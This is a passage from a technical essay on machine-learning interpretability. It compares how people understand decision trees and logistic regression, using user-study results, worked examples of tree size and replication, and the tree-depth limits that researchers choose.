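The tree's lead over the logistic regression is very unlikely to be chance on either task (*p* < 0.0000001, after correcting for multiple comparisons). The logistic regression did better than the neural network on the "what if" task (*p* = 0.003) and on getting both answers right (*p* = 0.0006). On the first task, Slack and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between the logistic regression and the neural network, perhaps because their worksheets were so similar. "What if" answers about the neural network were not distinguishable from guessing.

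Guessing would give 50%, so these percentages overstate how many participants worked out the answer. If everyone either worked out the first answer or guessed, about 54% worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. On that assumption, nearly three quarters of the participants failed at the logistic regression even though every step was written out for them. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people did not understand the task. The worksheet also made the logistic regression look harder than it was, because participants could have skipped the last step and looked at the sign of the total. The logistic function gives at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more.

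In the "what if" task, 83% of those who got the first answer right also answered the second correctly for the tree, compared with 72% for the logistic regression. The task should have favoured the logistic regression if people used its additive form, because they only had to multiply the change in one feature by its coefficient and add the result to the old total. With the tree, they had to check whether the new value crossed a cut-off and, if it did, follow a new branch. The logistic regression has the property that Räz describes, but people with no training in the model seem to have gained little from it.

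### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also looked for a measure of difficulty that would work for any type of model. They counted the operations a computer performs to classify one case. At each split, a tree looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and compares the value with the cut-off. In their example, a leaf five splits down takes 17 operations and one ten splits down takes 32. Both figures fit

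operations = 3 × (splits on the path) + 2.

They had predicted, before collecting the data, that more operations would mean more time and more errors. People did take longer, but errors rose clearly with the number of operations only for trees. The other two models showed no clear trend, though their operation counts covered a narrower range. Some participants needed more than 30 minutes for a neural network, and they consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study took that many, so the failures could be due to either the number of operations or the type of model. The operation count also weights comparisons and multiplications equally, although multiplying −218 by 0.2 is harder for a person than checking whether −218 is below a cut-off.

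The trees had no depth limit and could still classify the test cases perfectly, so overfitting doesn't explain the errors on longer paths. The example tree has a path of ten splits although it uses only two features. Three of the four datasets were rotated, which presumably put the boundary between the classes at an angle to the feature axes. A sum can follow a slanted line exactly, while a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate it in steps.

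The operation count covers only one path through the tree. A tree whose longest path has ten splits can have from 11 to 1,024 leaves, but following that path takes 32 operations in either case. The two tasks are limited in the same way, because they concerned one input and one small change to it. Participants did not have to describe how a model behaves over all possible inputs, which is the kind of understanding Räz discusses. Slack and colleagues present the tasks as a minimum requirement, so a model is not interpretable if people fail them, but success does not show that people understand anything more.

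The test also guided participants through the arithmetic, so it shows how well people follow written steps. Dervovic and colleagues, by contrast, asked practitioners to predict outputs without giving them the formula. Because the test's data were synthetic, participants could not notice a model contradicting medical or financial knowledge, as doctors did when they caught the asthma rule.

### Other comparisons

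Later experiments do not always favour trees. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), about 200 people answered questions about what an explanation had stated and what it had left out. They were more often right about the unstated information when the model was a logistic regression than when it was a decision tree. This would be expected if an additive form lets people infer more than they have seen, but the evidence is weak because the estimated effect was only twice its standard error. Accuracy on the stated information did not differ significantly between the two models.

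In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six features. As an explanation, participants received a list of linear weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped most with the wines, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, where the relation between the features and the class was less linear. Participants found the tree's rules harder to apply from memory than with the diagram in front of them, but this was not true of the weights. With either explanation, choosing a change that would reverse the network's answer was harder than predicting the answer.

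Participants had to predict the network's output, not the explanation's, so an explanation that approximated the network badly would have seemed unhelpful even if it was easy to read. The result may therefore depend as much on the data as on the readers. It fits a rule of thumb from Rudin, Chen and colleagues, who recommend trees for categorical features that interact in complicated ways and generalised additive models for numerical features that interact at most in pairs.

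## How a tree outgrows a reader's grasp of the whole

Each new level of a full decision tree adds one question to a prediction and doubles the number of leaves. A full tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* leaves and (2^*d*) − 1 splits, but a person using it for one case answers only *d* questions.

| Depth (questions for one case) | Splits in the tree | Leaves | Share of the splits on one path |
|---|---|---|---|
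| 3 | 7 | 8 | 43% |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

Reading every leaf for ten seconds would take about five minutes in a tree of depth 5, almost three hours at depth 10, and four months without a break at depth 20.

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* treats depth as the bound on explaining one prediction and the number of nodes as the bound on explaining the whole tree. With a full tree of depth 10, a loan officer could deal with dozens of applicants and never see most of the splits. Logistic regression has no comparable gap because one prediction uses the coefficient of every feature that isn't zero for that case, so the calculation is often about as long as the model.

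Real trees are rarely full, but they can still be large. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary CART trees on three public datasets, with at least three cases required in each leaf. The leaf counts here are calculated from the average number of nodes, since a tree of yes/no splits with *N* nodes has (*N* + 1)/2 leaves.

| What the model predicts | Training cases | Nodes in the tree | Leaves | Features in a logistic regression |
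|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an offender reoffends within two years | 4,629 | 779 | 390 | 6 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 22,621 | 5,101 | 2,551 | 12 |
| Whether a person is a good or bad credit risk | 750 | 329 | 165 | 20 |

The credit data have the most features but produced the smallest tree, because there were only 750 cases to divide. The income tree has about one leaf for every nine training cases. If it were perfectly balanced, each prediction would take at most 12 questions, but CART does not aim for balance, so some paths are probably longer.

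Jo and colleagues compare models by "decision complexity", which they define as the minimum number of parameters needed to make a prediction. For a tree, they count all the nodes. This is a sensible measure of the whole tree, but it doesn't fit their definition, because a prediction uses only the nodes on one path. They also call all these trees globally interpretable, meaning that a person can wholly understand how the model decides, but for the tree with 5,101 nodes this is true at most in principle.

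### Which questions need the whole tree

How much of a tree a reader has to examine depends on the question. Explaining one applicant's prediction takes one path.

To describe the role of high debt, a reader has to find every split on debt and compare the predictions on its "yes" side with those on its "no" side. The loan tree has two such splits, and debt raises the predicted risk from 10% to 40% at one and from 40% to 80% at the other. A feature with only one split is not necessarily easier to describe. The only split on missed payments is at the top of the tree, so the comparison involves all four leaves.

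A reader has to check every leaf to answer "Who is predicted to default?", because any leaf could have that label. In a tree with 2,551 leaves, a reader who has checked 2,500 still doesn't have a complete answer.

### A short rule that needs a large tree

A tree can be very large even if its rule is short. Suppose a lender has a list of ten pairs of warning signs and predicts default for anyone who has both signs of at least one pair. The first pair is a missed payment and high debt, and the second is a recent job loss and a lack of savings. With only these two pairs, the natural tree is:

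- Has the borrower missed a payment?
  - No. Has the borrower recently lost a job?
    - No: will repay
    - Yes. Does the borrower lack savings?
      - No: will repay
      - Yes: will default
  - Yes. Does the borrower have high debt?
    - Yes: will default
    - No. Has the borrower recently lost a job?
      - No: will repay
      - Yes. Does the borrower lack savings?
        - No: will repay
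        - Yes: will default

The questions about the job and savings appear twice in the tree. They come next both for borrowers with no missed payment and for borrowers with a missed payment but no high debt. The branches of a tree never rejoin, so each group needs its own copy of the questions.

Every additional pair puts two splits at the top and two copies of the previous tree below them. If *S*(*k*) is the number of splits for *k* pairs, then

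*S*(*k*) = 2 + 2*S*(*k* − 1), with *S*(0) = 0, which gives *S*(*k*) = 2(2^*k* − 1).

For ten pairs, the tree has 2,046 splits and 2,047 leaves, 1,023 of which predict default. Its longest path has 20 splits, and each sign in the last pair appears in 512 places. The rule itself fits on ten lines, one for each pair.

Individual cases are still easy to follow. If each sign is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others, an applicant needs 5.7 questions on average, because the first complete pair settles the prediction. A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time might never notice that the 512 copies of the last pair are identical. To confirm that they are, the officer would have to check every copy, since a single copy with a different leaf would be an exception to the rule.

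Asking the questions in a different order cannot make the tree small. The rule predicts repayment for all 1,024 possible borrowers who have exactly one sign from each pair. A leaf can safely predict repayment only if the answers on its path show that at least one sign in each pair is absent. Any two of these borrowers are missing different signs in at least one pair, so they cannot share a leaf. Every tree for this rule that splits on one sign at a time therefore has at least 1,024 leaves.

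A decision tree can need the same checks in more than one branch. Pagallo calls this the replication problem in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*. A rule in DNF, or disjunctive normal form, groups conditions with "and" and joins the groups with "or". Her example is "*x*₁ and *x*₂, or *x*₃ and *x*₄ and *x*₅". The smallest tree for this rule has eight splits because it checks the last three features in two places. If a single split could test "*x*₁ and *x*₂" together, the tree would need only four.

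Pagallo points out that replication also makes a rule harder to learn, because it scatters the relevant examples over many parts of the tree. In the lender's tree, under the same assumptions as before, about 7.5% of borrowers reach the last pair. Out of 100,000 past loans, about 195 would reach the most common copy, and fewer than one on average would reach each of the rarest copies. The learner has to find the pair separately in every copy, often with too few loans to do so.

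Pagallo's program, FRINGE, looks for combinations of features near the leaves, adds them to the data as new features and trains the tree again. In one test, the rule to be learned was a random list of ten combinations, and the final tree had ten splits, each testing one of those combinations. *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning* (Pagallo and Haussler, 1990) reports that two methods that add features this way outperformed a standard tree learner on small random rules.

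A reader can also convert a tree into a list after training. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) gives a procedure that turns any tree into a simplified DNF and proves that two trees get the same DNF exactly when they always make the same predictions. For the lender's tree, simplifying the leaves that predict default gives back the ten pairs.

The procedure also makes a list for the opposite prediction. The rule expects a borrower to repay when at least one sign from each of the ten pairs is absent. There are 2^10 ways to choose one absent sign from each pair, so this list has 1,024 entries of ten conditions each. A person can express the same thing in a short sentence ("no pair is complete"), but that sentence doesn't fit the list's format.

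### A short sum that needs a large tree

Some rules are long when written as a tree or as a list of combinations, but short when written as a sum. Suppose the lender instead records nine warning signs and predicts default for anyone with at least five. This rule can be written as a point score, with one point per sign and a cut-off of five. A logistic regression can express the same rule with nine equal coefficients, a suitable intercept and a cut-off at 50%.

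The corresponding tree has 252 leaves. It splits on the first sign at the top, the second at the next level, and so on. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) constructs trees for rules of this kind in the same way. A path can end as soon as it contains five present signs or five absent ones.

If the fifth present sign comes at question *n*, exactly four of the *n* − 1 earlier signs were present. For *n* from 5 to 9, there are 1, 5, 15, 35 and 70 ways to choose those four, for a total of 126 leaves that predict default. By the same reasoning, 126 leaves predict repayment. Since all nine signs count equally, no other order of questions gives a smaller tree.

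The gap widens quickly. For "at least ten of nineteen", the sum has 19 equal weights and the tree has 184,756 leaves.

The tree for nine signs also makes it hard to see that all the signs count equally. The first sign appears once, at the top, while the ninth appears in 70 places at the bottom. A reader would rank the first sign highest if they judged importance by position, but lowest if they judged it by number of appearances.

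FRINGE did not solve this problem. Pagallo tested it on a majority rule with 11 features, and both her program and the standard tree learner performed poorly. She thinks such rules are difficult because even their shortest DNF contains many combinations. The shortest DNF for "at least five of nine" contains 126, one for each way of choosing five signs.

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) addresses the similar problem of diagonal boundaries, which also require many splits in a tree. It uses a linear formula to choose which of several small trees handles each case.

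On data about defects in steel plates, three such trees with at most 21 nodes in total reached about 68% accuracy on the training data, while a single tree with the same accuracy had 39 nodes. The comparison leaves out the nine weights in the linear formula, which slightly favours the mixture. The researchers call the single tree too large to be conveniently plotted and interpreted, but they did not test this on readers.

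### A short tree that a sum cannot express

Logistic regression also has trouble with some short rules. Suppose borrowers default exactly when they have one of the two original problems, a missed payment or high debt, but not both. The tree needs only three splits. A logistic regression with a 50% cut-off has to give negative log-odds to borrowers with neither problem or both, and positive log-odds to borrowers with one:

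- neither problem: *β*₀ < 0
- only a missed payment: *β*₀ + *β*₁ > 0
- only high debt: *β*₀ + *β*₂ > 0
- both problems: *β*₀ + *β*₁ + *β*₂ < 0

Adding the two middle lines shows that 2*β*₀ + *β*₁ + *β*₂ must be positive, but adding the first and last lines shows that it must be negative. No coefficients can satisfy both conditions, however much data the lender has.

Adding an interaction term fixes this. With *a* and *b* standing for the two problems as before, −1 + 2*a* + 2*b* − 4*ab* equals 1 for borrowers with exactly one problem and −1 for everyone else.

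A plain logistic regression also cannot represent the lender's pairs of warning signs, even when there are only two pairs. A regression with one interaction term for each pair can, using ten terms and an intercept. The same predictions can be described briefly as a list or as a sum of interactions, so the tree was large because of the form of the model.

Other functions are complicated in any form. Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 different rules for assigning a yes or no to each combination. Fewer than 2^1,000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so in any fixed language, fewer than one rule in 16 million can have a description that short. Most possible rules therefore take almost as much space to describe as a complete table of answers. Useful rules are presumably simpler than a random one, but a reader cannot tell from a tree's size alone whether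 a shorter form exists.

### What a growing tree loses first

According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a growing tree loses simulatability first, and later loses decomposability if it also combines features in complex ways. They describe a similar progression for logistic regression as it gains features and interactions.

Their survey gives two tests for whether a tree is simulatable. In a summary table, a tree is simulatable if a person can obtain its prediction unaided, without a mathematical background. In the text, the person must also be able to reason about the model as a whole. The tree for the lender's ten pairs passes the first test at every leaf, but it would probably fail the second for a reader who doesn't already know the rule. The two tests correspond to the distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* between the work needed for one prediction and the total size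 of the model.

It is less clear that growth alone makes a tree lose decomposability. The question "Does the borrower have high debt?" means the same at the bottom of a tree as at the top, but the borrowers who reach it at the bottom are harder to describe. Lipton's example of a node for patients with high blood pressure needs only one condition. In the lender's tree, some copies of the last pair are 18 splits down, and the borrowers who reach them have nine signs and lack nine others. That description is accurate, but a loan officer would not recognize these borrowers as a group.

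The last stage depends on what algorithmic transparency means. If it means understanding the training procedure, size makes no difference, because CART follows the same steps whether it produces four leaves or 4,000. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the term to mean understanding how the model gets from an input to an output. A tree with one plain question at each split also stays transparent in this sense as it grows, because a person can always follow a path.

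### Working memory and the size of a tree

Researchers often use a number from psychology to define "small". In 1956, George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) mentions this as a reason to limit the size of explanations, but notes that one item can be a complex chunk. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for a lower limit of about four chunks.

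Brüggenjürgen and colleagues apply Miller's number to trees. They recommend a depth of 2, at which a full tree has seven nodes, including its leaves. They say that a tree of depth 3, with up to 15 nodes, can already be difficult to understand.

This conclusion depends on what counts as an item. A limit of seven leaves would allow 13 nodes. A limit of seven splits per path would allow a depth of seven and up to 128 leaves. Under Cowan's limit, a full tree of depth 2 is too large if the items are nodes but acceptable if they are leaves.

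Chunking makes the number even harder to apply. Someone who recognizes the pattern in the lender's first tree can remember it as "go through the pairs until one is complete", which replaces 2,046 splits with one instruction and a list of ten pairs. The tree for nine signs becomes "count to five". Both shortcuts require the reader to notice a pattern that is hard to see in the diagram.

A more basic objection is that nobody has to memorize a tree drawn on paper or a screen. A reader following one case only needs to keep track of the current place in the diagram, however large the tree is. Memory matters more without a diagram, as in part of the experiment by Rawshan, Wang and Lim, or when a nurse has to apply a rule at the bedside.

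Even with a diagram, memory can limit how well a reader understands the whole tree, because the reader has to compare distant parts of it. Taking notes reduces the load on memory but takes time. Someone willing to spend a day on a tree can learn more about it than a memory limit of seven items suggests, so that limit seems a poor basis for a fixed cut-off on tree size.

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2023) cites a different limit, from Feldman (2000). According to the paper's summary, people can understand logical rules with a complexity of up to 5 to 9, depending on their ability. Complexity here means the number of conditions in the shortest equivalent formula, counting repetitions.

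They use this limit to argue that the rule for each leaf should be short. The limit would allow a depth of 5 to 9. A full tree of depth 9 has 512 leaves, so the limit does not guarantee that anyone can understand the whole tree. The limit also works poorly when applied to the whole rule. The lender's ten pairs contain 20 conditions, more than twice the upper limit, yet the list is easy to use. The rule "at least five of nine" takes even more conditions when written only with "and", "or" and "not", although most people can apply it by counting.

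### The limits that researchers choose

Published limits on tree size vary much more than these arguments suggest. One of the loosest comes from *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), which uses trees to explain image classifiers. It states that interpretability falls as the number of nodes rises exponentially with depth, but calls a depth of 10 "a good candidate" based on a computational analysis. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019), also on image classifiers, reports that its trees' accuracy levels off beyond about 10 levels, and favors shallower trees of similar accuracy.

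| Work | Greatest depth | Most leaves possible | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brüggenjürgen and colleagues | 2 | 4 | About seven items in working memory |
| Jo and colleagues | 3 | 8 | People can picture the whole rule and trace its predictions |
| Guidotti and colleagues | 3 | 8 | A compact tree highlights the most influential features |
| Nemecek and colleagues | 4 | 16 | The tree fits on an A4 page and leaves enough data in each leaf |
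| *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* | 6 | 64 | Path length, and earlier work on compact trees |
| *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* | 10 | 1,024 | Computational analysis |

The loosest of these limits allows 256 times as many leaves as the strictest, partly because the trees serve different purposes. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues use several trees at once, so they have more reason to keep each one small.

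Nemecek and colleagues require at least 50 cases in each leaf so that they can train a further model there. With only 100 loans, the lender's tree could have at most two such leaves. The lender could raise this limit by collecting more data, even if the loan officers got no better at reading trees.

Their other reason, fitting the tree on an A4 page, is modest but practical, because a reader who can see the whole tree at once can compare its branches without turning pages. But how many leaves fit depends on the print size and the length of the labels, and a tree that fits may still be hard to understand.

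The reason Guidotti and colleagues give depends on the most influential features appearing near the top. In the loan tree, the two features were almost tied for first place, so a strict depth limit could remove a feature that is almost as informative as one it keeps.

None of the stated reasons is a comparison of how well people understand trees just below and just above the limit. All six limits also apply to depth, and a depth limit restricts the work of following one case through the tree more directly than it restricts the tree's size. A tree with ten splits in a single line has a depth of 10 and 11 leaves, while a full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves. A depth limit of six would exclude the first tree and allow the second.

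## What experiments on tree size have found

Few experiments have varied the size of a tree and tested how well people could use it. The most detailed one, reported in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), put 98 questions to researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people answered the first set of questions, and 52 of them answered every set. This last group consisted of 26 students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, 19 data-mining experts with doctorates, and 7 other IT specialists with little or no experience of trees.

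The trees sorted 101 animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and reptiles, by features like whether the animal lays eggs or has a backbone. They had between 3 and 11 leaves, and some had splits with three or four branches instead of two. Four of the six tasks had right and wrong answers:

- *Classify:* find the class of an animal from a list of ten facts about it.
- *Explain:* say which facts about an animal would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which would not matter for the tree to put it in a different class.
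- *Validate:* check whether the tree agrees with a statement, for example that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
- *Discover:* find a property that is unusual for a class, such as being unable to fly among birds.

| Task | Questions | People | Average time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 52 | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
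| Validate | 23 | 52 | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The other 19 questions asked for opinions about whole trees.

The classification score probably overstates how well people follow trees, because they already knew about animals. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees – Survey Design Validation*, an earlier test of the survey by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, reproduces a question about an animal with hair, milk and four legs. Anyone who knows what a mammal is can answer it without the tree. Slack and colleagues used invented data to rule out prior knowledge, and only 77% of the general public's answers were correct.

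The score for validating is inflated for a different reason. Those questions had only two possible answers, so people who guessed would be right about half the time. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, about 92% worked it out. Correcting for guessing in the same way barely changes the score for classifying, where people chose from seven classes.

### How deep a question goes

The survey's main innovation was to record the depth of each question, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer it. Questions about the same tree can have different depths. In the previous section's seven-leaf tree for two pairs of warning signs, a borrower with a missed payment and high debt reaches a leaf after two splits, while a borrower with a missed payment, no high debt and a recent job loss reaches one after four.

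Piltaver and colleagues compared the same people's answers to questions that differed by one step in depth, with the number of leaves and of branches at each split the same or nearly the same. In the classify task, people were significantly slower on the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. Depth did not affect how often they were right. More leaves also made people slower, but only on questions that went beyond the top of the tree, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for depth.

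One would expect this if people follow one path and ignore the other branches. Extra leaves elsewhere can still slow them down by crowding the diagram.

In the validate and discover tasks, the number of leaves mattered nearly as much as depth. The researchers attribute this to people having to examine more of the tree. To check a statement about amphibians, for example, a person has to find the leaf or leaves where the tree puts amphibians, then read the conditions that lead there.

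People answered 97.6% of questions correctly when classifying an animal but 72.8% when discovering an unusual property. The difference may partly reflect the extra searching, since classifying takes only one path through the tree. The discover task was also less familiar. Its trees showed how many animals of a class reached each point, and people had to work out that a small number in one branch indicated an exception. Experts answered 89% of these questions correctly and students 64%, although both groups saw the same trees and did equally well on validation, so at least part of the difficulty must come from knowing how to interpret such a tree.

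The survey had only eight "discover" questions, covering four trees, which was too few to separate the two explanations. The number of leaves seemed to matter more in this task than in the others, but its effect was not statistically significant.

The wording of a question had a larger effect than question depth, leaves, branches or any other property of the tree. When people had to verify a negative statement, they were slower, made more mistakes and found the question harder. A loan officer may therefore find it harder to check "borrowers in this group do not have high debt" than to check a positive statement about a somewhat larger tree.

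### Judging the tree as a whole

People also rated whole trees on a five-level scale from "very easy to comprehend" to "very difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues describe a tree as very easy if a person can use it on first reading, remember it easily and explain it to somebody without looking at the diagram. They describe it as very difficult if the person cannot use it without the diagram and can explain it only when both people can see the diagram.

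The ratings come closer to measuring holistic understanding than the timed tasks do, but they record what people believed they could do. Participants did not have to redraw a tree from memory or explain one to another person.

The average ratings of eleven trees had these correlations with the trees' properties, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose in a perfectly straight line:

| Property of the tree | Correlation with rated difficulty |
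|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branches at each split | 0.17 |

The number of leaves and the number of nodes gave different results because some trees had splits with more than two branches. A tree with nine leaves needs eight splits if they are all yes/no, but four if they are all three-way. The higher correlation for leaves suggests that people judged a tree more by how many outcomes it had than by how many questions it contained.

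Depth was a much worse guide than the number of leaves to how easily people understand a tree, and a direct comparison also suggests that depth matters little. Piltaver and colleagues showed people two trees, each with nine leaves and three-way splits, one with a depth of 2 and the other with a depth of 4. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no difference, the average preference was only 0.15. About a third of the participants saw no difference, and those with a clear preference were evenly divided. This evidence favours limiting the leaves instead of the depth to help people grasp the whole tree.

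The researchers had expected the number of leaves to do badly. In Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees – Survey Design*, they argued that simple measures of size do not correspond well to comprehensibility, and they planned the survey to find a better one. They eventually proposed two measures that take the paths into account:

- the sum of the depths of all the leaves, which had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings
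- the same sum with each split on a path counted by its number of branches, which had a correlation of 0.90.

The loan tree has four leaves at a depth of 2, so the first measure is 8 and the second is 16. Weighting each leaf by its share of the cases raised the second correlation to 0.94. The weighted measure is the average number of branches a person has to choose from when following one case, which is 4 in the loan tree.

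Even this version did not predict ratings better than a plain count of the leaves. Still, a measure of the work for one case predicted ratings of the whole tree surprisingly well, probably because path length and the number of leaves grow together in trees this small. A full tree of depth 10 would have many leaves but relatively short paths, and nobody in the survey saw such a tree.

The correlation of 0.97 is therefore good evidence only about small trees. It comes from eleven averages, which hide disagreement between people, although most individual ratings were within one level of the average. None of the trees had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend". The researchers kept the trees small so the text would be legible, reasoned that people rarely use large trees in practice, and warned against generalizing to more complex ones. The ratings cannot show whether difficulty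 would keep rising steadily at 20 or 50 leaves, level off, or jump at some point where people give up.

### Layout and feature names

In the survey's last task, people saw two trees side by side and said which was more comprehensible. Most of the pairs differed only in how the software had drawn them. The researchers converted the answers to a scale where 0 means no difference and 3 means much more comprehensible:

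| Preferred version | Other version | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain-text printout | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Coloured diagram | Plain diagram | 1.10 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order of branches | 0.56 |

By these averages, printing a tree as plain text did more harm than increasing its size from four leaves to ten. Replacing the names of features, values and classes with meaningless labels did almost as much harm as the extra leaves. This result supports Lipton's distinction between decomposability and simulatability, because the labels do not change the steps on a path.

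Meaningful names also let readers use what they know about the subject. Piltaver and colleagues recommend them for this reason, and warn against ambiguous or misleading names. A loan officer who sees "high debt" may assume it means the borrower's total debt, when the lender recorded only credit-card balances.

The ordered layout puts the simplest cases on the left, where readers of English, Slovenian or Croatian usually begin. Almost half of the participants saw no difference between it and the random order, 42% preferred it, and fewer than 10% preferred the random one. The researchers suspect that layout matters more in larger trees. This seems plausible, because a reader comparing distant branches depends more on knowing where to look.

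Each of these comparisons reflects people's opinions of a single pair of trees. People may have preferred the coloured diagrams partly out of habit, since they had used that style throughout the earlier tasks. The survey did not measure whether a better layout or better names made anyone faster or more accurate.

### Tables, rules and beginners

An earlier experiment found that size affected accuracy as well as speed. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested four ways of presenting a model: decision tables, trees of yes/no splits, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. A decision table lists combinations of feature values with the prediction for each. For the 100 loans, it would have four entries, one for each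 kind of borrower.

The participants were business students with no experience of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use. Piltaver and colleagues report that larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers.

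The business students' lack of experience may explain why size reduced their accuracy but had little effect in the 2016 survey, where most people had some training. The tasks also differed, since the survey's statements contained at most two conditions and nobody in it had to decide whether two whole trees were equivalent. People in the survey checked statements and classified cases quickly and with few errors, whereas the business students found checking a statement considerably harder than classifying a case.

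A table that lists every combination doubles in length with each yes/no feature, while a tree can stop early on some branches. The success of tables therefore doesn't mean that a lender should convert a large tree into one. With few features, a table should make cases easier to compare, because the same question is always in the same place. That advantage would presumably shrink once the table no longer fitted on a page.

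### When people prefer larger models

In another study from 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. The students found the trees easier to understand than the rules. On at least one of the two datasets, they also found larger models harder to understand.

Later researchers cite this study for opposite conclusions. Piltaver and colleagues take it as evidence that understandability falls with size. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists it among studies in which larger models can be more interpretable. Both can be right if the relation between size and understandability differed between the datasets.

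Piltaver and colleagues suggest that some of the simple trees may have seemed less comprehensible because they conflicted with what the students already knew. A lender could have the same problem with a tree that uses only missed payments. The tree is easy to follow, but an experienced loan officer may reject it because it ignores how much debt a borrower has.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments of individual rules from online workers and found no strong preference for simpler rules. A rule with more conditions may seem more convincing because it includes more of what the reader expects to matter. These judgments measure whether people accept a rule, not whether they can apply it or notice a mistake in it.

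People may also need larger explanations, regardless of taste. Lage and colleagues mention a qualitative study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. An explanation that omits part of a model may be easy to read but insufficient for predicting what the model does. The loan officer's one-question tree doesn't have this problem because it is the whole model.

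### Longer lists of rules and new concepts

Lage and colleagues asked which kinds of complexity slow people down most. They tested decision sets, in which each rule applies independently of the others, so the results apply to trees only by analogy. They told participants that a machine had learned either which foods aliens prefer or which medicines are right for them. They used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about human diets or diseases.

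People predicted the system's recommendation for an alien, checked a suggested recommendation, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the suggestion was right. Each person took part in one of six experiments. These covered three kinds of complexity, each with both the recipes and the medicines:

- the length of the model, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and either 2 or 5 items in the outcome of each rule
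- the number of intermediate concepts, with 1, 3 or 5
- the number of times the relevant facts appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5.

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules. A lender could define "overstretched" as having high debt and either a missed payment or a recent job loss, and then write rules about overstretched borrowers, or it could spell out the full combination each time. Lage and colleagues tested both versions.

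Each extra line added about 1 second to the time for a correct answer, and each extra concept added about 6. Going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. Repeating the same facts made no significant difference. The effect of length is less certain than the effect of concepts, because the paper's text reports a significant effect of length only for the recipes, while its table of results gives stronger evidence for the medicines.

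People took about 8 seconds longer for the recipes and 13 seconds longer for the medicines when the rules used named concepts than when they spelled out the combinations. The researchers had expected named concepts to help, since people would have fewer conditions to read. Looking up an unfamiliar definition may take longer than reading a long line. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster when they recognized them, so the delay may shrink once a reader knows the term.

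This is a reason for caution about methods such as FRINGE, which shrink a tree by combining features into new ones whose meaning the reader has to learn. The smaller tree may be worthwhile if the combination already has a familiar name in the lender's business. Otherwise, counting splits will make the new tree look easier to understand than it is.

The small effect of repetition is weak evidence about the copied branches of a large tree. The experiment repeated a fact at most five times in a short list, while a large tree can repeat a branch in hundreds of distant places.

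Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through an online platform but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore come from people who could already use such rules, and provide little evidence about the majority who could not.

### Learning a tree by heart

In the experiments described so far, people had the model in front of them. A doctor applying rules for referring patients may have to do so from memory, so each additional rule is one more to remember. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) studied how to train people to classify cases themselves. More rules convey more knowledge, but too many can overload the learner, so the researchers looked for the most useful subset.

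In one study, researchers first used decision trees to teach people to recognize cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. People's understanding of the material correlated with characteristics of the trees. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict comprehension from these characteristics and used it to select trees for teaching. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, selecting trees this way significantly improved both people's understanding and their classifications.

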